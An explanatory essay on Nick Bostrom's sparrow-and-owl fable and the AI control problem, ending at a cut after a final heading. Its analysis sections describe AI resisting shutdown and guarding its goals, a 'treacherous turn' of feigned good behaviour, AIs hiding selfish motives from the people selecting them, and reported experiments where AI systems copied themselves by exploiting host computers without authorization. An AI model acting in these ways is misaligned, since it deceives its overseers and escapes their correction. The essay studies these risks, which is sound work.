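# Bostrom's Unfinished Fable of the Sparrows and the Owl Egg

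## What happens in the fable, and what book does it open?

"The Unfinished Fable of the Sparrows" is a one-page story that opens *Superintelligence* (2014), the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that might one day far outthink people. A flock of sparrows decides that an owl would make a useful servant. Most of the birds fly off to look for an owl egg, leaving the question of how to tame an owl for later. Two or three stay behind to work on that question, and the story ends before the others return.

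The fable comes before the preface of Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Oxford University Press published the book in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. The publisher also ran the fable on its blog in August 2014, as *The unfinished fable of the sparrows*, but left out the last sentence.

### The book and where it came from

As a graduate student in philosophy and physics in the 1990s, Bostrom joined the transhumanists, a loose movement of people who hope technology will free humans from aging and death. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists worked together on humanity's long-term prospects. James Martin, a futurist who had made a fortune in technology, provided the initial funding. The institute was planned to last three years but ran for nineteen,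 until a long quarrel with the university's philosophy faculty led to its closure on April 16, 2024.

The Future of Humanity Institute did not focus mainly on artificial intelligence at first. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of its longest-serving researchers, recalls that the ethics of human enhancement took up much of the early years, partly because grants were available for it. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks, the dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently wreck its future. He had sketched chapters on bioengineering, nanotechnology, and other threats, but many of these came to seem less compelling to him while the chapter on AI kept growing. Khatchadourian (2015) reports in *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile, that Bostrom eventually pasted that chapter into a new file, which became *Superintelligence*.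 People were already passing around an early manuscript at a conference the institute ran in January 2011. A study group at the institute debated the drafts, and its members turned some of the arguments into papers of their own.

The finished book has fifteen chapters. The first two cover how soon such machines might arrive and by what routes, and nearly all the rest is about what would happen next and what people could do about it. Bostrom says in the preface that his argument does not depend on a breakthrough being near. In the expert surveys he reports, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Writing in 2014, Bostrom thought these figures put too little weight on the later dates.

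Bostrom had already published another fable, "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant," in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2005. In it, he used the story of a kingdom ruled by an insatiable dragon to make a moral case for defeating aging. He also rewrote Pascal's wager, the old argument for betting on God, as a conversation between Pascal and a mugger from another dimension.

### The story

It is nest-building season, and after days of hard work the sparrows sit chirping in the evening light. One says they are all small and weak, and imagines how easy life would be if an owl helped them build their nests. A second suggests the owl could look after the elderly and the young. A third wants it to give advice and watch for the neighborhood cat. The cat is the only danger anyone mentions here, and what owls eat never comes up in the fable.

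Then Pastus, "the elder-bird," proposes that the flock send scouts in every direction to find an abandoned owlet, or maybe an egg. A crow chick might also do, "or a baby weasel." He thinks this could be the best thing to happen to them since the opening of "the Pavilion of Unlimited Grain in yonder backyard," presumably a bird feeder. The sparrows are thrilled and chirp at the top of their lungs.

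Scronkfinkle, a one-eyed sparrow "with a fretful temperament," objects. He predicts that the scheme will be the flock's undoing, a strong claim for which he gives no reasons. But he asks only that the sparrows "give some thought" to taming owls before they bring one home. He does not ask them to give up the idea of an owl, or even to have a working method before the search begins.

Pastus does not dispute that taming matters, and he agrees that it sounds "exceedingly difficult." But he answers that finding an egg will be difficult enough, so the flock should start there and think about taming once it has succeeded in raising an owl. A quick reader may miss that this puts off taming past both the discovery of the egg and its hatching.

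Scronkfinkle squeaks, "There is a flaw in that plan!" But the flock has already taken off, so he never gets to say what the flaw is.

Two or three sparrows stay behind. Bostrom does not name them, though Scronkfinkle is surely one. They try to work out how to tame an owl and soon discover that Pastus was right about how hard this is, especially with no owl to practice on. They keep at it as best they can, constantly afraid that the others will return with an egg before they have solved "the control problem."

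The action ends there, with no egg found and no owl tamed. In one more sentence, Bostrom says he doesn't know how the story ends and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

Although Pastus is on the wrong side of this cautionary tale, Bostrom treats him generously. Pastus correctly judges how hard it is to tame an owl, and the birds who reject his plan end up confirming his judgment. But he sees the difficulty as a reason to leave the work until later, while the birds who stay behind see it as a reason to start at once.

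Bostrom's institute honored lone dissenters. It had one meeting room named for Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer who talked his captain out of a nuclear strike during the Cuban missile crisis, and another for Stanislav Petrov, a second Soviet officer who prevented a nuclear catastrophe. Khatchadourian noticed a general sense there that a few technical people, working in obscurity and against the consensus, might save the world. Scronkfinkle resembles these dissenters, but unlike Arkhipov he fails to persuade the others.

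### Superintelligence, control, alignment and AGI

The fable mentions "the control problem", a technical term that Bostrom defines in the preface that follows. It is the problem of how to control what a superintelligence would do or, more plainly, how to make sure that such a machine does what its makers intend. In the fable, the equivalent problem is how to tame an owl.

Bostrom tentatively defines a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest." Deep Fritz, a chess program of the time, does not qualify because it was good only at chess. When a system far surpasses people in just one field, he adds the field to the name, as in "engineering superintelligence." The definition does not depend on what the intellect runs on, and his second chapter also considers enhanced human brains and computer copies of scanned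 ones. It also does not require consciousness. Bostrom grants that consciousness might matter a great deal morally, but his subject is what a superintelligence would do.

People who work on AI now more often speak of alignment, which means giving an AI system goals and conduct that fit what people want. The word covers much of the control problem, though not quite all of it. In his chapter on control, Bostrom separates two families of methods. The first limits what the system can do, for instance by shutting it in a box without access to the outside world or by setting tripwires that reveal dangerous behavior. A strong cage for the owl would be a method of this kind, and it would give the sparrows some control without making the owl any more aligned. The second family shapes what the system is trying to do, which is closer to alignment.

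The remaining term is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which means a machine with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks. This rough meaning is widely shared, but there is no agreed exact definition. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the kinds of tests psychologists give people and scored from 0 to 100%.

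*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both versions, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way and so is a poor yardstick for generality. It proposes looking at how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead. The objection to the word "general" is reasonable, but the rough sense is enough to follow Bostrom's argument, because he needs human level only as a stage on the way to something well above it. In the surveys he reports, that stage meant a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. He thought it more likely than the surveyed experts did that superintelligence would follow soon afterward.

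### The owl on the cover and the jokes inside

The owl also appears on the book's cover. The journalist Alex, who profiled Bostrom in 2014 for the magazine of the members' club Soho House, mentioned in passing ten years later that Bostrom drew it himself. This is easy to believe, since Alex had looked at Bostrom's art while preparing the profile. Khatchadourian, visiting the institute in 2015, saw a digital collage by Bostrom on display and heard how Bostrom had come up with the institute's black diamond logo after a designer's version turned out to look like a toilet sign.

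Bostrom tells the fable in a mock-antique voice. Scronkfinkle's warning begins with "Quoth he," Pastus's answer with "Replied Pastus," and the bird feeder stands in "yonder backyard." Most of the humor comes from using such a grand style for sparrows. The style also makes the ending effective by contrast, because the remaining sparrows' last worry is expressed in the flat language of a research proposal.

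The rest of the book has long stretches of dense analysis, with occasional touches of the same humor. In the preface, Bostrom directs readers who want more detail to the endnotes, then warns in the first endnote that not all of them contain useful information. He also admits in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong, and the endnote to that reads, in full, "I don't know which ones." Khatchadourian calls Bostrom's sense of humor deadpan. As a graduate student in London, Bostrom did stand-up comedy to learn to communicate better.

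In the second chapter, Bostrom starts a section on how someone might program a general intelligence with a warning not to expect a blueprint. None exists, he says, and if he had one he would certainly not have put it in a book. A few pages later he discusses whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running the copy as software. He calls this the limiting case of taking inspiration from nature, "barefaced plagiarism." In an endnote, he solemnly records the minority view that the Sun revolves around the Earth, which about a fifth of American adults hold.

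The mood is much darker by the last chapter, though Bostrom opens it with a joke he credits to a colleague. The joke is that winning the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, shows that a person was capable of accomplishing something important and that he didn't. Bostrom later compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb, with no adult in sight.

Bostrom calls the remark harsh but draws a point from it. In his view, a discovery moves knowledge from a later date to an earlier one, and its value lies in having the answer sooner. If someone else would have found the same proof a few years later, and nobody needed it in the meantime, the world has gained little from the talent spent on it. The discoveries that matter most are the ones people need by a certain date. The sparrows who stayed behind need an answer by a date they do not know.

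## What do the owl, the egg and the sparrows stand for, and how well do they fit?

Bostrom doesn't explain what the fable stands for, but one phrase reveals most of it. In the last line of the action, he calls taming the owl "the control problem," the book's own term for controlling the machine. The dedication to Scronkfinkle and his followers is a second hint, because the followers can only be people.

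Everything else is a reader's interpretation, even the obvious parts. Bostrom came closest to explaining his method in *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Andy Fitch, where he said that he comes up with his fables intuitively and that they reflect his model of the world. So the story should broadly agree with the book, but it would be a mistake to expect every animal to have a separate meaning.

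### Who is who

The owl surely stands for superintelligence, though the fit is loose. An owl is stronger than a sparrow and hunts better, whereas a superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, outthinks people in nearly every field. But in both cases the weaker party wants the stronger one's help and has no obvious way to make it obey.

The jobs the sparrows have in mind resemble three types of system that Bostrom describes in his tenth chapter. An owl that gave advice would be an oracle, his term for a system that answers questions. An owl that built nests on request would be a genie, which carries out commands. An owl that guarded the flock against the cat at its own discretion would be something like a sovereign, which pursues broad aims on its own initiative. These jobs require very different amounts of trust, but the flock lists them together. Bostrom may not have planned the parallel,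 since a small bird might want these things anyway.

The egg stands for the first system that could grow into a superintelligence. Bostrom uses a similar image in the book's abstract, where he asks whether people could construct a "seed Artificial Intelligence" and set its starting conditions so that humanity survives an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid self-improvement that takes a machine far past human level. The egg is an imperfect match, though, because an owl egg can only become an owl, and owls stop growing. A seed AI works on its own design, so it may depart from the one its makers gave it, and nobody knows where its growth would end.

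Pastus would also settle for a crow chick or a baby weasel. At most, the list suggests that there is more than one way to acquire a powerful helper. The three animals don't match the five routes to superintelligence in the book's second chapter, which are artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological improvement of human brains, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organizations. Pastus would accept any of the animals, but Bostrom does not treat the routes as interchangeable. He told Fitch that he gives brain emulation some chance of being the way to general machine intelligence but thinks synthetic AI more likely, and his fourteenth chapter considers which of the two ought to come first. Perhaps the weasel is only a joke, though a dark one, because crows and weasels raid nests and all three animals eat small birds or their young.

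The remaining sparrows stand for the few people working on the control problem in 2014, and the dedication makes this one of the safer guesses. The comparison fits less well than it did. In the same interview, Bostrom said that people now took the problem seriously, which had been his first aim, and that the task now was to recruit bright researchers to an existing technical agenda.

Bostrom also hoped that the people who build AI and the people who work on its safety would merge into one community. He wanted to avoid a situation in which developers feel treated as villains, band together defensively and deny that there is any risk. In the fable, the flock splits at once and the two groups never speak again. A reader who took the sparrows as a guide to organizing the work would learn the opposite of what Bostrom recommends.

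The cat may stand for dangers that people face with or without AI, and Pastus for whoever leads the search, but little in the book supports either reading.

### Taming one owl and domesticating owls

Scronkfinkle asks for some thought about "owl-domestication and owl-taming," but biologists distinguish the two. According to *Origin, Migration, and Reproduction of Indigenous Domestic Animals*, taming is a conditioned change in an animal's behavior, while domestication is a genetic change in a bred lineage that predisposes its members toward human company. *The Australian dingo* uses an example from the geographer Jared Diamond, who notes that Hannibal's war elephants were tamed wild animals, as are the work elephants of modern Asia. A calf does not inherit its parents' training, so it has to be tamed as well.

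With one egg, the sparrows could at best tame an owl. Domestication would take a breeding population, many generations, and some influence over which owls have chicks. Scronkfinkle wants the sparrows to think about domestication before the first owl arrives, but without owls he could only think about it. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* discourages using "domesticate" for something people do. On its account, wheat evolved new heritable traits in response to what ancient farmers were doing, so the farmers did not domesticate it. If that is right, domestication is probably not a technique that even a careful sparrow could work out in advance.

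For AI, taming would mean getting an existing system to behave. *What Human-Horse Interactions may Teach Us About Effective Human-AI Interactions* (2024) compares an AI's initial training to the phase in which a wild horse learns to accept people. A second phase, habituation, prepares the horse or the AI for the place where it will work. Domestication would mean choosing, over a long series of models, which ones to build, copy and release.

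The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that present AI counts as domesticated. Biologists usually judge domestication by who controls reproduction, and people control how AI systems are produced. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. Developers can also be expected to discard systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit, much as owners have long done with dogs that bite. Boudry and Friederich were responding to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolutionary forces will influence which AIs succeed and spread, even though humans oversee their development. Hendrycks expects those forces to favor selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich reply that blind selection tends to favor selfishness, but selection by breeders need not.

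They add that something can be domesticated and still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army that selected its AI systems for lethality would be domesticating them in the same sense. Animals can also go feral once they regain control of their own breeding.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two theoretical biologists and an AI researcher, disagreed with Boudry in 2026 about how close AI is to going feral. The three distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human direction. Boudry thought they had overstated the danger. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he argued that the outcome depends entirely on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made two points relevant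 to the owl. First, breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behavior, so every test may miss a rare and catastrophic fault. Second, AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments, in some cases by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers without authorization.

They concede that this self-copying is not yet a consequence of evolution. It still weakens the argument from domestication, which assumes that people control every copy. Their point about judging by behavior would hold even if people had that control. Bostrom raises a related worry in his twelfth chapter, where he lists evolutionary selection among the ways to give a machine values. He warns that a powerful search can find a design that meets the formal criteria but isn't what the searchers wanted.

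The line between taming and domestication is also less sharp for machines than for elephants, so Scronkfinkle's habit of running the two words together suits AI better than it suits owls. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a proposal to let AI agents pick up their priorities from experience among people, recalls Farmer and Belin's 1991 suggestion that artificial life would evolve as cultures do, by passing on acquired behavior directly. A developer can train one model, copy it a million times, and begin the next model from the result. A whole line of models can therefore inherit the behavior that one of them learned, along with any flaw in its training.

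### An owl is found, but an AI is built

The sparrows look for an existing animal whose nature is already settled, while AI developers make the thing themselves. A commenter, gallabytes, raised this difference in September 2014, in the discussion under the first session of KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014), an online reading course on Bostrom's book. gallabytes wrote that with AI, people have "the luxury and challenge of making the thing from scratch," and that if all goes correctly, "it'll be born tamed." Another commenter, Ben Pace, replied that no analogy is perfect and that this one still gets the main point across.

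That answer is too generous about the fable, because the difference is the main reason for hope in Bostrom's own preface. He writes that people have one advantage: "we get to build the stuff." In principle they could build a superintelligence that protects human values, but he thinks the control problem looks quite difficult and that people will probably get only one chance at it. So Bostrom corrects the fable within a page or two, and he and gallabytes want the same outcome.

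Bostrom was more explicit with Fitch, saying that he would not rely on keeping an AI in a box or hiding information from it, which he regards as extra precautions. He said the main effort should go into making sure the machine is on people's side, so that it is safe even if it gets out of the box. "Born tamed" is a fair description of that aim.

The condition "if all goes correctly" is hard to meet. Bostrom thinks nobody could write down everything people care about, with every trade-off, and get it right on the first attempt. He prefers what he calls indirect normativity, which gives the machine the task of working out what people would have wanted if they had known more and had 40,000 years to think about it. The makers then have to specify only the procedure for finding the answer, though they still have to get the machine to act on the answer.

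Present-day AI falls somewhere between a found owl and a machine built to plan. Engineers write the learning procedure and choose the data, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine how the system behaves. In this respect it resembles hatching an egg under carefully chosen conditions, and those conditions affect the result. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an attempt to make language models more compassionate toward animals by training them on a small number of synthetic documents. The effect was stronger when the documents tied compassion to the AI's default persona. It also survived later training on other material better than compassion taught through instructions and model answers.

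This is modest support for gallabytes's point that how a value is instilled affects how well it lasts. But the experiment tested only one value, which the researchers measured through the models' reasoning about animal welfare. It doesn't show whether a far more capable system would act on such a value when that meant giving something up.

### Owls eat sparrows

A more damaging objection is that the story assumes a superintelligence would be dangerous, which is the point in dispute. Readers already know that owls prey on small birds, so they need no further argument that it is dangerous for sparrows to bring one home.

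Heylighen (2026) gives the objection a biological basis in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Living things, owls included, have to keep themselves going against constant wear and threat, so natural selection has given them drives toward food, safety and offspring. A language model of the kind behind ChatGPT has no such history, and nobody has to build such drives into a machine. The model produces text for other people's use and takes its goals from their prompts, so Heylighen thinks it has no drive to dominate anyone or even to preserve itself.

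Bostrom's answer is in his seventh chapter and has two parts. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal a system pursues for its own sake. Intelligence alone will not make a machine kind or cruel. Bostrom illustrated this for Fitch by separating two meanings of "empathy." One is the ability to tell what other people think and feel, which a superintelligence would have in abundance. The other is caring about it. Psychopaths often have the ability without the concern, and use it to manipulate people. Bostrom expects an AI to lack this concern unless its makers succeed in designing it in. The Oxford Martin School quotes him as seeing "no reason to think" that such machines would have human-friendly goals by default.

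This does not yet make the machine dangerous. A system might be indifferent to people and spend its days proving theorems. The second part of the answer, instrumental convergence, is supposed to close the gap. Some things are useful for almost any final goal, so systems with very different goals will tend to seek them as means. Bostrom discusses five:

- self-preservation, because a system that no longer exists cannot pursue its goal;
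- goal-content integrity, which means keeping its present goals, because a future self with other goals would not pursue this one;
- cognitive enhancement, because better thinking makes for better plans;
- technological perfection, because better tools get more done with the same materials;
- resource acquisition, because most projects can use more energy and matter.

Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It isn't hostile to people, but it would resist being switched off, because that would mean fewer paperclips, and it would eventually seek the materials that people live on and are made of.

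The argument does not depend on evolved drives, so Heylighen's biological objection alone cannot refute it. Any goal a user types into a prompt could give an AI a reason to preserve itself. Heylighen also argues that language models absorb human values along with facts because they learn from human writing, and that no intelligence could tell what is relevant without values. Finally, he argues that nobody could compute a complete measure of how good every possible outcome is, so the perfect maximizer in the paperclip story cannot exist.

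Neither objection is decisive. A swindler has to understand what matters to his victim, but that doesn't make him benevolent. A planner can also protect what it needs without computing everything first, just as a chess program defends its queen even though it cannot search the whole game. Heylighen's doubt that real systems will pursue one goal as relentlessly as the paperclip maker is better founded. The orthogonality thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and instrumental convergence describes tendencies in a system that plans toward a goal. Experiments are needed to find out how far a trained model is such a system. Boudry, who takes evolutionary dangers seriously, likewise wrote in Quillette that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation fit together.

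If Bostrom's two theses hold, they justify replacing the owl more than keeping it, because the owl is obviously dangerous but for the wrong reason. An owl threatens sparrows because it wants to eat them. The machine in the seventh chapter threatens people because they use things it could use, or because they might switch it off. A more faithful fable would need a large bird that eats seeds, bears no ill will to anybody, and wants every twig in the garden for its own nest. Sparrows would find it much harder to worry about that bird, and a large part of the book's purpose is to get readers to worry about something like it.

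One defense of the image is that Scronkfinkle's request makes sense even if nobody knows what owls eat. A flock that plans to bring home a stronger animal should find out what the animal wants, whether that is sparrows, twigs or mice. On this reading, the fable is about the flock's failure to ask, and it does not depend on the owl being hostile. But the reader has to ignore the well-known fact that owls eat small birds.

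### One owl, one flock

The fable has one flock that wants one owl, whereas AI has many developers, who compete with one another and release one system after another. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for it to dominate everyone else. If it would, the fable's simplification matters little, because the first owl would determine what happens to every flock.

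The fable is not much help if the leaders stay close together. The eleventh chapter covers that case, a world with many competing powers, where people can do badly without any predator. Its section "Of horses and men" discusses wages and unemployment using the example of the horse, which lost most of its work to cars and tractors. Tractors weren't built to harm horses, but people needed fewer horses and stopped breeding as many.

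Because the fable has only one flock, the sparrows also have no reason to hurry except enthusiasm. In chapter 14, Bostrom describes how a race between projects can push each of them to take more risk. If another flock were also looking for eggs, Pastus could argue that waiting would only let that flock get the owl, which would be a better argument than any he makes in the story.

Writers disagree about whether more owls would make the sparrows safer. Hendrycks thinks competition brings out the worst in AI systems. Boudry and Friederich look at nuclear energy and aviation, two other risky technologies, and conclude that ruthless market competition need not produce ruthless products. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects the systems that serve people slightly better to multiply at the expense of the rest. This works only as long as buyers can tell a docile system from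 one that acts docile. Boudry and Friederich grant that a selfish AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its motives, but they object that this presupposes the selfishness it was meant to explain. Their objection is sound against a purely Darwinian argument, but instrumental convergence, which they expressly leave aside, would give an AI a motive to hide without any history of selection.

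### Gorillas, cubs and a mother

Several other analogies change one or another of the assumptions in the owl fable. In the best known, from Bostrom's preface, the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and the fate of people could come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. The physicist Marcelo Gleiser (2014) presented this analogy alongside the sparrows in a column written soon after the book came out, and asked whether humans would become the future gorillas, living on the goodwill of machines.

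The gorillas fit the argument of the seventh chapter much better than an owl eating a sparrow does, because although poachers do kill gorillas, people also endanger them simply by wanting their land. But the sparrows chose to look for an owl, and one of them objected, whereas gorillas never made a decision about humans. The comparison shows what it is like to be the less intelligent species but doesn't show how to avoid it, which may be why Bostrom next discusses the advantage of being the builder. In a grimmer version he gave Fitch, the closest precedent for superintelligence is the rise of *Homo sapiens*, and the losers are the Neanderthals and *Homo floresiensis*. Heylighen's objection applies to both versions, since humans, like owls, have evolved appetites.

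A much older story is closer to the owl. In Aeschylus's *Agamemnon*, a tragedy first performed in 458 BC, the chorus sings of a man who reared a lion cub in his house. The cub had lost its mother's milk, and he held it in his arms like a nursing child. It was gentle with the children and delighted the old. In the translation in Sententiae Antiquae's *The Tale of the Lion Cub* (2023), the animal in time "exhibited its parents' character". It returned the household's care by slaughtering the sheep, until blood covered the house. The chorus has Helen of Troy in mind. Bostrom need not have borrowed from the play, since the dangers of raising a wild animal are common knowledge.

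The lion's household goes further than Pastus does, because it raises the animal with affection, and for a while this appears to work. Good behavior in a young animal is weak evidence of how the adult will behave, but the fable can't show this because its owl never hatches. The cub is gentle when small and violent when grown, without having planned the change. In Bostrom's treacherous turn, by contrast, an AI behaves well while weak because it expects to gain by it.

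Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, uses a tiger instead of an owl. In CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* (2025), he said people today are like somebody with a "really cute tiger cub," who should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. He called this the best way to understand the situation "emotionally," and that claim is about right. As an argument, the comparison has the same weakness as Bostrom's, since a tiger is as much a natural predator as an owl. The timing is different, because people already have the cub in Hinton's version and the search that takes up most of Bostrom's story is over.

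In the summer of 2025 Hinton added a different comparison, suggesting that developers give superintelligent machines something like maternal instincts (Fortune, 2025). A baby is far weaker than its mother and understands far less, but it gets much of what it needs from her because she cares about it. The EFE news agency used both images when it reported on Hinton's talk in Tenerife in October 2026. In the version published by ABC Color, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), the tiger cub is the danger, and the possible remedy is a machine that resembles a mother more than an obedient assistant.

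Of all these images, the mother departs furthest from the fable. The sparrows want a servant, though one also wants it to look after the young. Hinton gives up on obedience and asks for care, which amounts to Bostrom's preference for shaping an AI's motives over confining it. The comparison is weakest on the source of that care, because evolution gave mothers their attachment to their children but did nothing similar for machines, so the builders would have to supply it. Heylighen is reassured that machines lack drives such as a hunger for power, but they also lack a mother's instincts.

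Hinton also questioned whether a protective instinct would last in systems that surpass human abilities and can change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). Goal-content integrity, one of Bostrom's instrumental goals, is a partial answer. A machine with the goal of protecting people has a reason to keep that goal, because a later version without it would protect them less well. But goal-content integrity preserves bad goals as readily as good ones, and it would not prevent a machine from damaging its goals by accident while rewriting itself. If the builders got the instinct slightly wrong, the machine might permanently restrict people's freedom in order to protect them.

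## Why should the taming come before the egg?

Pastus and Scronkfinkle argue about whether to find an owl egg or learn to tame owls first, not about what owls are like. Each has a better case than his few lines in the fable suggest.

### The two arguments

Pastus reasons roughly as follows:

1. To get any use out of an owl, the flock has to find an egg and tame what hatches from it.
2. Finding an egg is difficult.
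3. Taming an owl is exceedingly difficult.
4. The flock loses nothing by leaving the taming until it has raised an owl.
5. So the flock should find the egg first and think about taming afterward.

Bostrom has him state the second and third steps but not the fourth, which the conclusion depends on. A flock can do two hard jobs one after the other only if the second can be put off until the first is done.

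Scronkfinkle never gets to name the flaw he sees, but the fourth step is the obvious candidate. His own argument would then be something like this:

1. Taming an owl is exceedingly difficult, so it will probably take a long time.
2. Once an untamed owl has grown up, the sparrows are too weak to correct it or send it away.
3. The time between having the owl and the owl being too strong to correct may be shorter than the time taming takes.
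4. The sparrows can make some progress on taming without an owl.
5. So they should start on taming before they have one.

The time in the third step can be called the grace period. Both birds accept that taming is very hard, so they differ mainly over how long the grace period will be. Pastus is right only if it lasts at least as long as taming takes. Scronkfinkle's argument requires only a fair chance that it will be shorter, because the flock could lose everything if Pastus is wrong. Scronkfinkle's argument also depends on its fourth step, which is open to doubt because the birds who stay behind have no owl to practice on.

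Pastus could have made a better argument than the one he gives. A sensible planner often starts with the step most likely to fail, to avoid wasting effort on the others. If the flock will probably never find an egg, years spent on taming are probably wasted. That is a reasonable case for sending most of the birds out to search, but two or three should still work on taming, because wasting their labor would be much less bad than losing the flock.

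### An illustration in years

Suppose, for illustration, that finding the egg takes 10 years, learning to tame an owl takes 15, and the grace period is 2. The sparrows then have to know how to tame an owl by year 12.

If the sparrows start on taming when the egg arrives, they finish in year 25, which is 13 years too late. If they start today, they finish in year 15, which is 3 years too late. If they start today and also slow the search by 3 years, the egg arrives in year 13, the grace period ends in year 15, and they finish just in time.

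Slowing the search does nothing for a flock that waits for the egg, because its work on taming starts later too. It always misses the deadline by the taming time minus the grace period. A flock that starts today can use the whole search as working time, so it succeeds if

taming time ≤ search time + grace period.

Changing only the grace period gives these results:

| Grace period | Taming begun when the egg arrives | Taming begun today | Slowing of the search still needed if taming begins today |
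|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 15 years late | 5 years late | 5 years |
| 2 years | 13 years late | 3 years late | 3 years |
| 5 years | 10 years late | just in time | none |
| 10 years | 5 years late | 5 years early | none |
| 15 years | just in time | 10 years early | none |

If the grace period is 15 years or more, Pastus is right that taming can wait. From 5 years up to 15, starting early is enough without slowing the search. Below 5 years, even an early start fails unless the search slows down. Someone can therefore agree with Scronkfinkle about starting today and still oppose slowing the search.

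The example may understate how late Pastus would be, because an owl that the flock has finished raising may already be too strong. In that case the grace period is over before he begins taming, and he is 15 years late instead of 13. The example also treats the taming time as fixed, though having more birds or an owl might shorten it.

Starting early is also pointless if taming is either impossible or very easy. At the Royal Society in London in 2015, Khatchadourian watched an audience member tell Bostrom that people can't control even basic computer worms, and that they will have to work with advanced AI, or for it, without necessarily containing it. Bostrom answered with some frustration that people tend to think the problem is either hopeless or easy enough to solve itself, and that both views imply nobody needs to make an effort now.

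The computer scientist Ernest Davis leans toward the second view. In *Review of SuperIntelligence*, he criticizes the book for treating ethical behavior as an especially difficult problem in AI research. He thus rejects the one premise that both sparrows accept. In the example, Pastus's plan would work if taming took 2 years instead of 15. But the leading developers' statements in 2026 make clear that they don't treat the problem as easy.

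### Why Bostrom expects little time

Bostrom's fourth chapter is about the "takeoff," the passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. He distinguishes a slow takeoff, which lasts decades or centuries, from a moderate one of months or years and a fast one of minutes, hours or days. People could try a safety method, watch it fail and try another during a slow takeoff, but in a fast one everything would depend on preparations they had already made, and they might notice nothing unusual until it was too late.

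He expresses the speed as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply most of the effort, but beyond what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it. If recalcitrance then stays constant and effort grows in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows linearly. So self-improvement alone does not guarantee a fast takeoff, which also depends on how quickly the system becomes harder to improve.

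Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) gives a simpler reason to expect some acceleration. A human-level AI moved to hardware twice as fast could think twice as fast, without any new ideas about software.

Bostrom also worries that there will be little warning. He once described to Khatchadourian how researchers might work for decades to match the intelligence of a mouse, then a chimp and then, after incredible labor, the village idiot. The brains of a village idiot and a genius are almost identical, so the step from one to the other might be trivial by comparison. Progress could look slow and unalarming until the machines were one step from radical superintelligence.

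The grace period may be shorter than the takeoff, because a system could learn to evade correction well before it became superintelligent. Even a takeoff lasting several years might therefore leave people only months to fix their mistakes.

A short grace period is more frightening if the flock can't try again with another owl. Bostrom expects only one chance, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences. Engineers learn a great deal from accidents, but the first serious accident here might leave no chance to apply the lessons. Laws and institutions could also run short of time. Forethought warns in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that an intelligence explosion would by default leave no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

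### Changing the order

Bostrom's practical answer, in chapter 14, begins with his technological completion conjecture. He thinks that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If he is right, they have little say in whether a technology arrives, but they can affect how fast it comes and perhaps what comes before it.

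Bostrom derives from this the principle of differential technological development, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against danger. *Differential progress*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that he offered it as an alternative to slowing all technology.

Slowing everything down equally would make the sparrows' problem worse. At half speed, the search would take 20 years and taming 30. If they started both at once, with the same grace period of 2 years, they would be 8 years late instead of 3. At the original speed, they could solve the problem by slowing only the search by 3 years or by shortening the taming time from 15 years to 12. The sparrows would accept the second remedy more readily, because nobody would have to wait longer for an owl.

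The principle is hard to apply when work is both protective and dangerous. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it easier to control, but it also makes the model a better product, and the income can pay for a more powerful one. Protecting a model from thieves is an easier case, since it reduces a danger without making the model more capable.

### "A.I. is eons away"

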